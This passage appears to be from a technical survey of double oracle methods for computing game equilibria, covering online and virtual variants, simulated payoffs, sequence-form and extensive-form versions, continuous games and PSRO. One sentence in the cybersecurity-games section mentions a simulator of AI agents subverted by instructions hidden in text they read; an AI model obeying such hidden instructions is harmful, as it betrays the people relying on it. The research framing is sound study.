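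Ordinary double oracle can solve each restricted game by running multiplicative weights to convergence instead of using linear programming, but this differs from Online Double Oracle in two ways. It may take thousands of weight updates between oracle calls, whereas Online Double Oracle calls the oracles after every update. Its oracles also compute best responses to an equilibrium of the restricted game, whereas in Online Double Oracle they compute best responses to average play, which may be far from such an equilibrium.

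Double oracle also needs both players to cooperate in solving each restricted game, whereas a player using Online Double Oracle has the regret guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mixture only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, but a no-regret player learns to play paper. Dinh and colleagues tested this in poker against an opponent limited to 20 pure strategies. Their player soon made a profit, while a player using a double oracle method with approximate responses earned a nearly constant amount.

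They also compared how quickly the methods approach equilibrium in 15 matrix games with 56 to 1,933 strategies. The equilibrium supports were small, with 23 of 1,470 strategies in Connect Four and 3 of 888 in StarCraft. Online Double Oracle converged faster than multiplicative weights, fictitious play and double oracle in almost all of the games. But speed here is measured in weight updates, including all those that double oracle needed to solve its restricted games, so the comparison is a poor guide when oracle calls take most of the time.

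In Leduc poker and the even smaller three-card Kuhn poker, Dinh and colleagues counted oracle calls instead. Online Double Oracle again reached a smaller gap than the other double oracle methods. However, Dinh and colleagues added random noise to the best responses of some of the competing methods, so those comparisons are not entirely fair.

### Virtual Double Oracle

Online Double Oracle discards what it has learned about old strategies whenever it adds a new one. Wang and colleagues' *Virtual Double Oracle* keeps this information and gives each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the set from the start.

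This does not require replaying any rounds. A strategy's total payment over t past rounds is t times its payment against the opponent's average mixture q̄, by the same linearity as before. A new row i therefore enters with weight

exp(−η t M(i, q̄)),

and the algorithm only has to store the opponent's average. The oracle responds to this average too, over the full history instead of the period since the last addition.

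For example, suppose two incumbents have weights 2 and 1, and a newcomer's record gives it a weight of 3. The new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the first incumbent is still twice as likely as the second. Online Double Oracle would give each strategy probability 1/3.

The regret bound depends on the logarithm of the total weight, so adding weight raises the bound. In the example, the total rises from 3 to 6, which increases the logarithm by ln 2, or about 0.69. For a player who starts with one strategy, the sum of these increases replaces ln n in the earlier bound. Online Double Oracle's bound instead includes the logarithm of the set's size for every restart, and these terms add up to about k ln k. If the increases from insertions sum to at most a constant times k, and the learning rate is set to match, Virtual Double Oracle's gap shrinks at a rate of order √(k/T).

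The first condition for this result is the linear limit on the insertion costs. This limit holds if a new strategy's share of the play never exceeds a fixed cap. With a cap of 90%, for example, each insertion cost is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. Wang and colleagues do not prove that such a cap always exists, but they measured the costs in runs of up to 65,536 rounds. The highest cost per strategy was 1.03 in Leduc poker and 3.96 in random matrices with 250 rows and columns. These runs used a fixed learning rate, not the one in the theorem.

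The second condition is that both players choose only from the strategies found by the end of the run. A strategy that neither oracle has found could still be a profitable response, so the gap in the full game may be larger. An exact oracle call for each player at the end measures the difference. Online Double Oracle has a slower rate, but its bound covers the full game. The new result's improvement in rate is also modest at practical sizes. With the 130 or so strategies found in Leduc poker, removing √(ln k) improves the rate by a factor of about 2.2, ignoring constants.

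Keeping the full history can make the weights too extreme. With the learning rate of 1/11 used in the experiments, an average advantage of 0.05 per round over 1,000 rounds makes one strategy's weight 94 times another's. Wang and colleagues therefore also test a discounted version, which divides the exponent by a number β whenever it adds a strategy. With β = 50, the ratio in this example falls to 1.1. A β of 1 gives the undiscounted method, and an infinite β gives equal weights.

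The table shows the gap after 200 oracle calls per player, divided by twice the game's largest payoff. The discounted column uses the β that worked best in hindsight. Unlike the original Online Double Oracle, the equal-restart method has oracles that respond to the opponent's full history.

| Game | Equal restart | Virtual Double Oracle | Discounted (β) | Ordinary double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
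| Kuhn poker | 0.00186 | 0.00182 | 0.00120 (2) | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 (2) | 0.0048 |
| Goofspiel, a bidding game, with four cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 (50) | 0.012 |
| Blotto, 10 units on 3 fields | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.0086 (2) | about 0 |
| Liar's dice, one five-sided die each | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 (2) | 0.104 |

Keeping the full history helped in four of these games but hurt in Blotto, where only the discounted version beat equal restarts. Discounting mattered even more with imperfect oracles. When each best-response action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one, the undiscounted gap in Leduc poker was 0.031, compared with 0.022 for equal restarts and 0.017 with β = 50. The pattern was the same in Goofspiel. Wang and colleagues suggest that the undiscounted method gives too much weight to early, poor responses. They have no rule for choosing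 β in advance.

Ordinary double oracle had the smallest gap in every game, often by a wide margin. These results give no reason to replace the linear program when the oracles are exact and the restricted game is easy to solve. But average play can have a smaller gap than an exact equilibrium on the same strategies. In Leduc poker, the equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies Virtual Double Oracle found had a gap of 0.027, almost three times the gap of Virtual Double Oracle's average play.

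### Payoffs that have to be simulated

All these solvers need the payoffs of the restricted game, and sometimes the only way to estimate a payoff is to run a simulation many times. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies games in which an attacker and a defender contest a computer network. Solving the restricted game takes milliseconds, but every pair of strategies needs its own simulations, so the number of simulations grows with the square of the size of the strategy sets. The games are not zero-sum, because the two players value outcomes differently, but the paper's error bounds also apply to zero-sum games.

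Suppose the solver finds an exact equilibrium of the estimated payoffs. According to the estimates, neither player can gain by switching strategies. A player can really gain only if the estimates undervalue the new strategy or overvalue the player's current mixture. If every estimate is within τ of the true payoff, each of these errors is at most τ, so neither player can gain more than 2τ. This standard bound depends on the largest error in the matrix, so a single bad estimate can make it useless.

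Lanier and colleagues tighten this bound by multiplying each error by the probability that the opponent plays the strategy involved. For the row player, errors in columns the opponent never plays then add nothing to the bound. Their tightest version also ignores errors in harmless directions, such as overvaluing a strategy the player does not use.

The entries that matter are those in which at least one player uses a strategy from the equilibrium support. With m rows, n columns, and supports of r rows and s columns, their number is

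ms + nr − rs.

In the four-target game, this comes to 15 of the 16 entries. The exception is the payoff when the defender guards and the attacker hits the target worth 2, since neither ever chooses that target. With 1,000 targets and the same supports, only 5,991 of a million entries would matter.

The supports are unknown until the game is solved, so Lanier and colleagues estimate them as they go. Their method trains small neural networks on every payoff simulated so far and uses them to predict the rest. It then solves many plausible versions of the game to estimate how often each player uses each strategy. For each pair of strategies, it multiplies the two estimated probabilities by the uncertainty of the predicted payoff, and it simulates the pair with the highest product next. Occasionally it picks a pair at random, because the networks can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty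 for strategies that they represent as similar.

They tested this in two artificial games with 21 strategies per player. In the first, the payoffs depend smoothly on a numerical quality of each strategy, and the second is a version of Blotto. Over twelve iterations, each player's set grew from 3 to 14 strategies. The last two columns show the most either player could still gain in the full game, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1.

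| Source of the payoffs | Simulation runs | Quality game | Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier and colleagues' method | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search, an older method | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random pairs, one constant for the rest | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Simulating every pair | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

With a third of the simulations, the method did about as well in the first game as simulating every pair, with no statistically significant difference, but it did worse in Blotto. Blotto is harder because more entries matter. In the full quality game, each equilibrium support has two strategies, so 80 of the 441 entries matter. In Blotto, each support has twelve, so 360 entries matter. Predicting the missing payoffs accounted for 62% of the improvement over random pairs, and choosing which pairs to simulate for the other 38%.

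In 240 further runs, the standard bound was typically 11.4 times the true possible gain, and the sharpest new bound was 2.3 times the true gain. Computing either bound requires the true payoffs, so both are useful for studying the method but not for certifying a defence. For certification, Lanier and colleagues provide a looser bound that assumes the highest possible payoff for every pair not yet simulated. This bound still requires simulations of all the pairs that the equilibrium uses, and it does not cover strategies that the oracles have not found.

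They also ran two network simulators. One models networks of AI agents that an attacker can subvert by hiding instructions in the text the agents read. The matrix for that game had 49 entries, 36 of them already known. The method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more entry, while a version that chose entries at random needed four.

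## Sequential games: adding moves instead of whole strategies

Every method so far adds whole strategies to the restricted game. In a game with many moves, a single strategy can take megabytes to store, and much of it may repeat earlier strategies. Double oracle can instead add individual moves and let the players combine them freely.

### Information sets

In a small poker game played with a jack, a queen and a king, each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a card that the other cannot see. The column player can check or bet another chip. If the column player checks, the higher card wins the pot. If the column player bets, the row player can either fold and give up the pot or call by adding a chip, and after a call the higher card wins.

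A game tree has a node for every position and a branch for every move. The cards can be dealt in six ways, so there are six nodes at which the column player chooses between betting and checking. But a column player with the queen does not know whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so must act the same way at both nodes. These two nodes form an information set, a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart.

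A pure strategy fixes a move at every information set. Here each player has three information sets, one per card, with two moves at each, and so has 2³ = 8 pure strategies. With 52 cards of different ranks, each player would have 2⁵² (about 4.5 × 10¹⁵) pure strategies, but the tree would still be small, with 2,652 deals and three possible endings for each. Working directly on the tree is therefore better, as *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes.

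The methods below assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) defines this formally by requiring all nodes in an information set to share the same history of information sets and moves for the player who moves there.

### The cost of mixing only at the start

A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before play begins. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can instead randomise separately at each information set and produce the same outcome probabilities. The two descriptions are equivalent when all plans are available, but not in a restricted game that contains only a few of them.

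*XDO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two tables for rock-paper-scissors. The column player chooses a table, and both players play one round there. The row player's plan must name a move for each table, so there are nine plans. The row player needs only three of them for an equilibrium: rock at both tables, paper at both, and scissors at both, each with probability 1/3. But when McAleer and colleagues ran the ordinary double oracle algorithm from random starting strategies, it added all nine plans in 122 of 150 runs.

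The problem is that each plan fixes a move at both tables. Suppose the row player has found only "rock at the first, paper at the second" and "scissors at the first, rock at the second". Playing more rock at the first table then means playing more paper at the second. The plan with rock at both tables uses only moves the player has already found, but the oracle has to add it as a new strategy. With ten tables, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans but only 30 moves. The ordinary algorithm can take exponentially many iterations on some game trees because of this same weakness.

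### The sequence form

Linear programming is hard to apply when players choose probabilities at every information set. If a player moves twice before an ending, the probability of reaching that ending contains the product of two of that player's own probabilities, so the expected payoff is no longer linear in them.

The sequence form avoids this by using the product as the variable. A sequence is a list of one player's moves, in order, along a path through the tree. Suppose the row player may bet after the column player checks, and the column player must then call or fold. If the column player checks a queen with probability 0.8 and then calls a bet half the time, the sequence "check, then call" has probability 0.4. The probabilities of "check, then call" and "check, then fold" must add up to 0.8, the probability of checking. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 recovers the probability of calling at that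 point. The robot's visit frequencies worked the same way.

Let x(σ) be the probability that the row player gives to sequence σ, assuming that the opponent and chance make the moves needed to continue it. For a column sequence τ, let g(σ, τ) be the total payment at the endings that σ and τ reach together, with each payment multiplied by the probability of the chance events on the way. The row player's program is then to

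minimise v(start)
subject to v(I) ≥ Σ_σ g(σ, τ)x(σ) + Σ_J v(J) for every column sequence τ,
x(∅) = 1, Σₐ x(σa) = x(σ) at every row information set, and x ≥ 0.

I is the information set where the last move in τ is made, or the start if τ is empty. J runs over the column player's information sets that can come next. At the optimum, v(I) is the most the column player can earn from I onwards, weighted by the probability that the row player and chance allow play to get there. ∅ is the empty sequence, before the player has moved.

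The original poker game with 52 cards has 105 sequences per player (two for each card plus the empty one) instead of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ strategies. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed this program in the 1990s. In a 1992 forerunner, Koller and Megiddo used a similar representation for one player and added the other player's strategies as constraints one at a time. Bošanský and colleagues describe this method as a kind of oracle algorithm for a single player.

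The program grows only in proportion to the tree, but the tree itself grows exponentially with the number of moves in a game.

### Building a valid restricted game

Bošanský and colleagues published early versions of a sequence-form double oracle algorithm in 2012 and 2013, and the full version in 2014. The algorithm restricts each player to a set of allowed sequences and solves this restricted game with the sequence-form program. It then computes best responses on the full tree and adds the sequences they use to the allowed sets.

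Unlike a whole strategy, a set of sequences may not specify a move at every information set. Each player therefore has a default strategy for the remaining information sets, such as always making the first legal move on a list. A rule like this takes almost no memory.

Play in the restricted game can also reach a node where the player to move has no allowed action, although the real game continues. The algorithm treats such a node as a temporary leaf. Its value is what the player to move would get by following the default strategy from then on against an opponent who plays a best response. This value is never better for the player to move than the value under correct play.

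A small example shows why the value matters. The row player can stop and lose 1, or continue. If the row player continues, the column player can go left, which gives the row player 1, or go right. After a move to the right, the row player loses either 2 or 3. The row player should therefore stop at once.

Suppose the restricted game allows every move except the last two. If the unfinished node had a value of 0, the row player would seem to lose nothing by continuing, so the row player would continue and the column player would go right. On the full tree, the row player's best response is to stop, and the column player's is to go right. The restricted game already allows both moves, so the oracles add nothing and the algorithm terminates with a wrong solution. If the default is to pay 2, the temporary leaf has a value of 2 and the row player stops. The solution is then correct, and the algorithm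 never needs to add either of the last two moves.

### Best responses on the full tree

The algorithm computes a best response by searching the full tree depth first, with the opponent's strategy fixed. At the opponent's nodes and at chance events, it averages the values of the branches, weighted by their known probabilities. At each of the searching player's own information sets, it must choose one move for all the nodes in the set.

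In the three-card game, suppose the column player always bets with the king, bets half the time with the jack, and never bets with the queen. After a bet, a row player with the queen faces a king twice as often as a jack. With weights of 1 for the king and 1/2 for the jack, calling loses 2 × 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 1 and folding loses 1 × 3/2 = 1.5, so the best response is to call.

The search skips branches that the opponent and chance never reach. It also abandons a branch that could not be part of a best response even if every remaining ending gave the highest possible payoff. At the opponent's temporary leaves, it can reuse the stored value, which was calculated assuming default play by the opponent and a best response by the searching player.

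### Why it ends at an exact equilibrium

As in the matrix version, the best responses give bounds above and below the restricted value, and when the bounds meet, the solution is an exact equilibrium of the full game. Only the proof that the bounds meet in every run is different.

If one player's best response does strictly better than the restricted value, it must use a missing move at some node that the restricted game already contains. Both players' sequences up to that node are already allowed, so the new move is playable as soon as the algorithm adds it. The restricted game therefore gains at least one sequence in every iteration that does not end the run, so there cannot be more such iterations than there are sequences in the full game.

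This argument depends on the pessimistic values at temporary leaves. In the example with a value of 0, the row player's best response was 1 worse for that player than the restricted value, so the bounds did not meet even though there was no missing move to add.

### Border patrol, phantom tic-tac-toe and poker

Bošanský and colleagues used three kinds of game to compare their algorithm with the sequence-form program for the whole game. The tests used one processor core and up to 10 gigabytes of memory.

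In the border patrol game, an evader tries to cross a network while two patrol units try to catch it. All of them move at the same time and cannot see their opponents, but the patrols can find tracks that the evader left. The evader can avoid leaving tracks by moving at half speed. Although the networks are small, the game trees have up to about 10¹¹ nodes.

Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. A player who tries an occupied square learns that it is taken and tries another. The poker games are variants of Leduc poker with more cards, raises or bet sizes.

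The table gives one detailed result for each kind of game, using the fastest version of the algorithm.

| Game | First player's sequences used | Second player's sequences used | Full program (s) | Double oracle (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border patrol, seven turns | 13.2% | 0.25% | 352 | 21 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.65% | 0.20% | out of memory | 17,589 |
| Poker, four raises and two bet sizes | 1.75% | 1.76% | 278 | 183 |

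In border patrol, the second player is the patrol, which used only 692 of its 273,099 sequences on the network that was hardest for double oracle. On a fully connected network, the full program took almost 100 seconds for six turns and ran out of memory for seven, while double oracle took less than 3 seconds for six turns and less than 5 for seven.

Solving phantom tic-tac-toe took almost five hours, most of it spent computing best responses. Replacing the random order of moves with one that tries promising moves first cut the time to about two hours. The order matters because it determines both the default strategy and the direction of the search.

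In poker, the full linear program was often faster than double oracle on the smaller variants and when Bošanský and colleagues increased the number of bet sizes. At 685,125 sequences per player, the full program ran out of memory, while double oracle could still solve the game. Double oracle spent up to 65% of its time on the linear programs for the restricted games, whereas in border patrol computing best responses took most of the time.

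Poker equilibria use more sequences than equilibria in the other games, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. Adding raises and adding bet sizes both reduced the share of sequences in the equilibrium to about 2.5%, but only the extra raises clearly favoured double oracle. Bošanský and colleagues suggest that long games suit the algorithm because one best response can add several moves along a path. In a short game with many alternatives at each node, the algorithm may need a separate iteration for each useful alternative.

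They also tested counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs a no-regret learner at every information set. At first, CFR approached equilibrium about as quickly as the double oracle algorithm, and faster in some poker games, but then it slowed down. In the border patrol game in the table, its gap was still 0.016 after an hour. It could not run on phantom tic-tac-toe, partly because this implementation kept the whole game tree in memory.

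The fastest version usually called only one oracle per iteration, choosing it by much the same rule as Halvorson and colleagues used for hider-seeker games. In border patrol, it took on average 88% as long as the version with two oracle calls per iteration, and in poker 82% as long.

### Extensive-Form Double Oracle

McAleer and colleagues' Extensive-Form Double Oracle (XDO) stores whole strategies but lets players combine moves from different ones. At each information set, a player can use any move that at least one stored strategy prescribes there. If the row player's stored strategies are "rock at both tables", "paper at both" and "scissors at both", the row player can use all nine combinations of moves at the two tables.

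The number of iterations is at most the total number of information sets, counting the players' final observations at the end of the game. In every iteration except the last, some player's best response beats the restricted equilibrium by more than the tolerance. It can do this only by using a move outside the restricted game, so the algorithm adds a move at some information set. That move lets the player reach at least one new later information set, and each information set can become reachable only once.

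A best response often adds moves in many places at once. Suppose chance picks one of k identical guessing games, both players see which, and each then picks one of n moves. One player wins if the moves match, and the other wins if they differ. XDO needs at most 2n iterations, however large k is, because each best response can add moves in all k games. If small differences in the payoffs give each game its own equilibrium probabilities, the ordinary algorithm can need at least k(n − 1) + 1 iterations, because there are k(n − 1) independent probabilities to set and mixing m strategies gives only m − 1 weights to adjust. With 100 games and three moves, this is at least 201 iterations.

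In Leduc poker, XDO reduced the gap to 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the iterations that ordinary double oracle needed. But according to the supplement to *XDO*, ordinary double oracle used payoffs estimated from 100 hands for each pair of strategies, while XDO solved its restricted games on the game tree. Some of the difference may therefore come from noise in the estimates.

XDO also needed fewer iterations than the sequence-form algorithm, because it adds moves throughout the tree instead of only along the paths that play is expected to follow under a best response. This makes its restricted game larger. On the example tree from Bošanský and colleagues' paper, the sequence-form algorithm starts with one playable move for each player. XDO starts with four for the player who has four information sets, including moves that may never matter.

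XDO does best when many moves are redundant. In a version of Leduc poker with two copies of every move, it reached a smaller gap than CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, after visiting the same number of game states. Its advantage was smaller in Oshi-Zumo, a game in which players bid coins to push a token across a board. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that these counts left out the states visited while computing best responses. The counts therefore understate XDO's work.

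### How long to spend on each restricted game

Even a few iterations can require a lot of computation. XDO usually solves its restricted games with CFR, whose gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. According to Tang and colleagues, XDO's code halves the solver's tolerance each time the restricted game expands. The number of rounds can then grow as 4ᵏ, where k is the number of restricted games. They measured k = 16 in Leduc poker, which makes 4ᵏ more than 4 billion.

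The supplement to the XDO paper gives a much gentler schedule, in which the tolerance starts at 0.35 and shrinks by 2% per iteration. At that rate, the number of rounds needed grows by a factor of less than two over 16 reductions. The growth is still exponential in theory, but it would hardly matter in a run of this length.

Tang and colleagues' alternative, Periodic Double Oracle, avoids the problem by calling the oracles after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the solver has reached a set tolerance. If the oracles find no new moves, the solver continues with the same game. Otherwise it restarts on the larger one. Once the solver has reached a gap of ε in a restricted game, the next oracle calls either find a new move or show that the gap in the full game is also at most ε. This limits the work on each restricted game, so the bound on total work grows only linearly with k.

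With oracle calls every 50 rounds, the method was much faster than XDO in Leduc poker. Its advantage over CFR+ was large when every move had a copy, but in ordinary Leduc poker it was slight and appeared only late in the run. These tests did count the states the oracles visited. The best interval between oracle calls varied by game, and long intervals slowed early progress in Oshi-Zumo.

In *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) set the interval according to the size of the restricted game. They also tried keeping the solver's accumulated regrets when the game grows, instead of discarding them. This sped up convergence in most of their tests, though they could not prove that it always helps.

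Their analysis suggests when double oracle should beat plain CFR. If the full game has S information sets and the last restricted game has X, the main terms in the bounds are proportional to S³ for CFR and kX³ for double oracle. With k = 16, double oracle has the smaller bound if X is less than about 40% of S. But both are worst-case bounds, so the comparison is only a rough guide to actual running times.

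### Games with no fixed length

All these guarantees assume a finite tree. Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika (2026), in *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game*, adapt XDO to a game that could go on forever. A traveller crosses a road network to a secret destination, while an attacker with secret capabilities changes the costs of the roads. The two take turns and see each other's moves, so each move can reveal information. The game ends only when the traveller arrives, so it never ends if the traveller keeps driving in circles.

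Ordinary XDO allows arbitrary default strategies, but here the defaults have to keep every calculation finite. The traveller's default is to take the shortest route to the destination, assuming every road has its highest possible cost. This route does not depend on the attacker's moves, so the traveller always arrives. The attacker's default is to leave the roads as they are, which turns the rest of the journey into an ordinary shortest-path problem. Both players start with these strategies, and whenever play leaves the restricted game, the opponent's default ensures that the best-response search ends.

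The oracles could still add infinitely many moves, so the usual proof of termination does not work. The new proof uses the positive cost of every road. If the cheapest road costs c and the expected total cost is at most B, the probability that the journey lasts n moves is at most B/(cn). Adding a move at step n can change the expected cost by at most about B²/(cn), which falls below any chosen tolerance once n is large enough. Only finitely many moves come before that point, so the algorithm ends with an approximate equilibrium, provided it solves each restricted game to within less than half the final tolerance.

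In one example, the traveller has two possible destinations and the attacker has two possible sets of road changes. The expected cost of the journey is 18.76 if neither player has a secret, 20.3 if only the attacker does, 14.7 if only the traveller does, and 18.41 if both do. In equilibrium, the attacker sometimes passes up a more damaging change to avoid revealing which others are possible, and the traveller sometimes sets out along a route that suits the other destination.

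## Infinite strategy sets and best responses found by learning

The proof that the double oracle algorithm ends assumes that each player has finitely many strategies and that both oracles are exact. If a strategy is a number that can vary continuously, such as the share of an army to send to a battlefield, the oracles may keep finding slightly better strategies forever. If an oracle is a program that learns by trial and error, its failure to find a better strategy does not prove that none exists.

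### A run that never ends

Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, study games whose payoff is a continuous function of both players' choices and whose strategy sets are compact. A set of numbers or vectors is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, like the interval from −1 to 1 with its endpoints. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that every such game has an equilibrium, although players may now mix over infinitely many strategies.

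In one of their test games, the row player picks a number r and the column player picks a number c, both between −1 and 1. The row player then pays

5cr − 2c² − 2cr² − r.

In equilibrium, the column player always picks 0.2, and the row player picks 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. The value is −0.48, so the column player loses 0.48 to the row player on average.

Suppose that the double oracle algorithm starts with c = 0 and r = 1. The first six iterations are as follows.

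| Iteration | Lower bound | Upper bound | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.125 | c = 0.75 |
| 2 | −5.375 | 0.125 | r = −1 |
| 3 | −0.700 | −0.419 | c = 0.375 |
| 4 | −0.550 | −0.480 | c = 0.1875 |
| 5 | −0.484 | −0.467 | c = 0.28125 |
| 6 | −0.482 | −0.478 | c = 0.234375 |

From the third iteration on, the row player mixes 1 and −1, and the column player mixes the nearest available numbers on either side of 0.2, in proportions that make their average 0.2. Against the row player's mixture, the column player's payoff is a parabola in c that has the same value at those two numbers, so its peak, which is the best response, is halfway between them.

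Each iteration halves the interval around 0.2. The gap is half the square of the interval's width, so each iteration cuts the gap to a quarter, and it drops below one millionth in iteration 13. It never reaches zero, because repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 0.75 never produces exactly 0.2.

### Why the mixtures still converge

The column player never finds 0.2 in this run, but the mixtures still approach the strategy of always picking 0.2, because both numbers in the mixture move towards it. Mathematicians call this weak convergence, meaning that the expected value of every continuous function converges, even if the mixtures never have the same support as the limit.

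Adam and colleagues prove that in every continuous game, if the double oracle algorithm runs forever, some subsequence of its restricted equilibria converges weakly, and the limit of any such subsequence is an equilibrium of the full game. With any positive tolerance, the algorithm stops after finitely many iterations.

To see why, let pₜ and qₜ be the row and column mixtures in iteration t.

1. Because the strategy sets are compact, some subsequence of the mixtures converges weakly. Call the limits p\* and q\*.
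2. Take any column c that the algorithm has found. In every later restricted game the column player could use c, so M(pₜ, c) ≤ M(pₜ, qₜ). In the limit, M(p\*, c) ≤ M(p\*, q\*). Because the payoff is continuous, the same holds for any column that is a limit of columns found.
3. Now take any column c in the full game. The oracle's response cₜ does at least as well against pₜ, so M(pₜ, c) ≤ M(pₜ, cₜ). By compactness, some subsequence of these responses converges to a column ĉ, which step 2 covers. In the limit, M(p\*, c) ≤ M(p\*, ĉ) ≤ M(p\*, q\*).

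So no column improves on q\* against p\*, and by the same argument no row improves on p\* against q\*. The upper and lower bounds also converge to the value, so the gap between them falls below any positive tolerance after finitely many iterations.

The theorem is stated for subsequences because the oracles may have to choose between equally good responses. Adam and colleagues give an example in which one player has two identical copies of an interval of strategies. If the oracle alternates between the copies, the mixtures jump back and forth forever, although the gap still tends to zero.

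They leave the speed of convergence as an open problem, but the packing argument for Kelley's method gives a crude limit. Suppose that the payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance in either player's choice. If the gap is above ε, one player's best response beats the restricted value by more than ε/2, so it must be more than ε/(2L) away from all of that player's earlier strategies. If both strategy sets are boxes of side l in n dimensions, the gap can be above ε in at most 2(2lL/ε + 1)ⁿ iterations. As with Kelley's method, this limit grows exponentially with the dimension and is of little use for predicting typical runs.

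### Fictitious play and three continuous games

Adam and colleagues compare double oracle with fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages converge to equilibrium in finite zero-sum games.

In the polynomial game above, fictitious play approached the value much more slowly than double oracle. It was also slower in a second game, whose payoff is based on a wavy test function by the mathematician Alex Townsend:

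−cos²((c − 0.1)r) − c sin(3c + r).

Here double oracle found a mixture of four numbers for the column player. The average strategy from fictitious play peaked at the same four numbers but also spread over the numbers around them. In both games, the oracles picked the best point on an evenly spaced grid, so the algorithms were solving finite approximations of the games.

The third game is a version of Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides an army among battlefields. In the classical game, the larger force wins a battlefield outright. The payoff therefore jumps when one force overtakes the other, so the theorem does not apply. Adam and colleagues smooth out the jump by making the result on a battlefield rise steadily from −1 to 1 as one player's lead goes from −s to s, where s is a small share of the army. An integer program then finds the best response.

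With three equally important battlefields and s = 1/32, the algorithm converged much faster from the three allocations that send the whole army to one battlefield than from a random allocation. The best way to beat a single known allocation is to send s more than the opponent to two battlefields and 2s less to the third, so a run that starts on a grid with spacing s can stay on it. When Adam and colleagues started with every allocation on this grid, the first restricted equilibrium already solved the full game. The grid gives each player 561 strategies for s = 1/32, or 153 for s = 1/16.

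They also ran the algorithm with ten battlefields and found that s seemed to affect convergence more than the number of battlefields did. They list Blotto among the games in which double oracle beats fictitious play, but they report no fictitious play results for Blotto.

### Policy Space Response Oracles

A grid search or an integer program can find best responses in these games, but not in a video game where each player makes thousands of decisions with limited information. Reinforcement learning can still find good responses there. It trains a policy, usually a neural network that maps a player's observations to actions, by playing many games and adjusting the policy to increase its payoff.

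In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use such training as the oracle in their method, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO).

1. Start with one policy per player that chooses its moves at random.
2. Play the policies against each other many times and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Compute a mixture over each player's policies from the table.
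4. Train a new policy for each player. Before each practice game, draw the opponent's policy from its current mixture.
5. Add the new policies, play the missing matches, and return to step 3.

The opponent's mixture stays fixed during step 4, so the learner can treat the opponent as part of its environment. Any single-player reinforcement learning method will therefore work.

If step 3 computes an equilibrium of the table, PSRO is double oracle with learned responses. Lanctot and colleagues were concerned that a response to an exact equilibrium is not trained on situations that the equilibrium never reaches, so they tried rules that give every policy a minimum probability. With ten policies and an exploration setting of 0.4, each policy gets at least 4%. In Leduc poker, this setting produced the smallest gaps of those tested, while a setting of 0.1 gave the highest winnings against a fixed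 opponent.

Training against a mixture also addresses another problem: two programs that learn only by playing each other can each become too dependent on how the other plays. Lanctot and colleagues trained several such pairs for a laser tag video game, then swapped partners between pairs. The swapped pairs' combined score was 34% lower on a small map and 72% lower on a larger one. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. These games are not zero-sum, because a tag earns a point without taking one from the other player, but the same kind of overfitting can happen in zero-sum games.

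In Leduc poker, PSRO initially approached equilibrium faster than neural fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious play that trains one network to best-respond and another to imitate the average of past responses. PSRO later levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended closer to equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to PSRO mixing whole policies at the start of the game, the weakness that Extensive-Form Double Oracle addresses. But PSRO won more against weaker fixed opponents, probably because it trains policies to exploit others.

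### What a learned response proves

Training may fail to find an improvement because it ended too early or the network was too small, so a run of PSRO can stop far from equilibrium.

The measured gap is therefore only a lower bound on the true gap. Suppose the column player's best response would win 5, but training finds a response that wins 4.6. Suppose the row player's best response would lose 4, but training finds a response that loses 4.3. The true gap is 1, while the measured gap is 0.3. Worse training would make the measured gap smaller, so a small measured gap can reflect either strong strategies or weak training. To compare two methods fairly, researchers have to test both with the same training procedure.

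Any improvement that training finds is real, apart from sampling error in the simulated games. But *XDO* notes that current deep reinforcement learning methods do not guarantee approximate best responses, so the earlier error bound for inexact oracles cannot give an upper limit on the gap.

### Training several policies at once

PSRO trains its policies one after another, and each new policy may have to relearn basic skills. The parallel version by Lanctot and colleagues fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once, each against a mixture of those below it in a hierarchy. In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) found that this version rarely converged, even in small random games with exact best responses. The lowest policies kept changing, which disrupted all the policies training against them.

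A second parallel method, Rectified PSRO, trains each policy only against opponents it already beats or draws with. McAleer and colleagues show how this can fail in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move. A win in the ordinary game is worth 1, and the fourth move beats each of the others by 0.4, so the equilibrium is to always play it.

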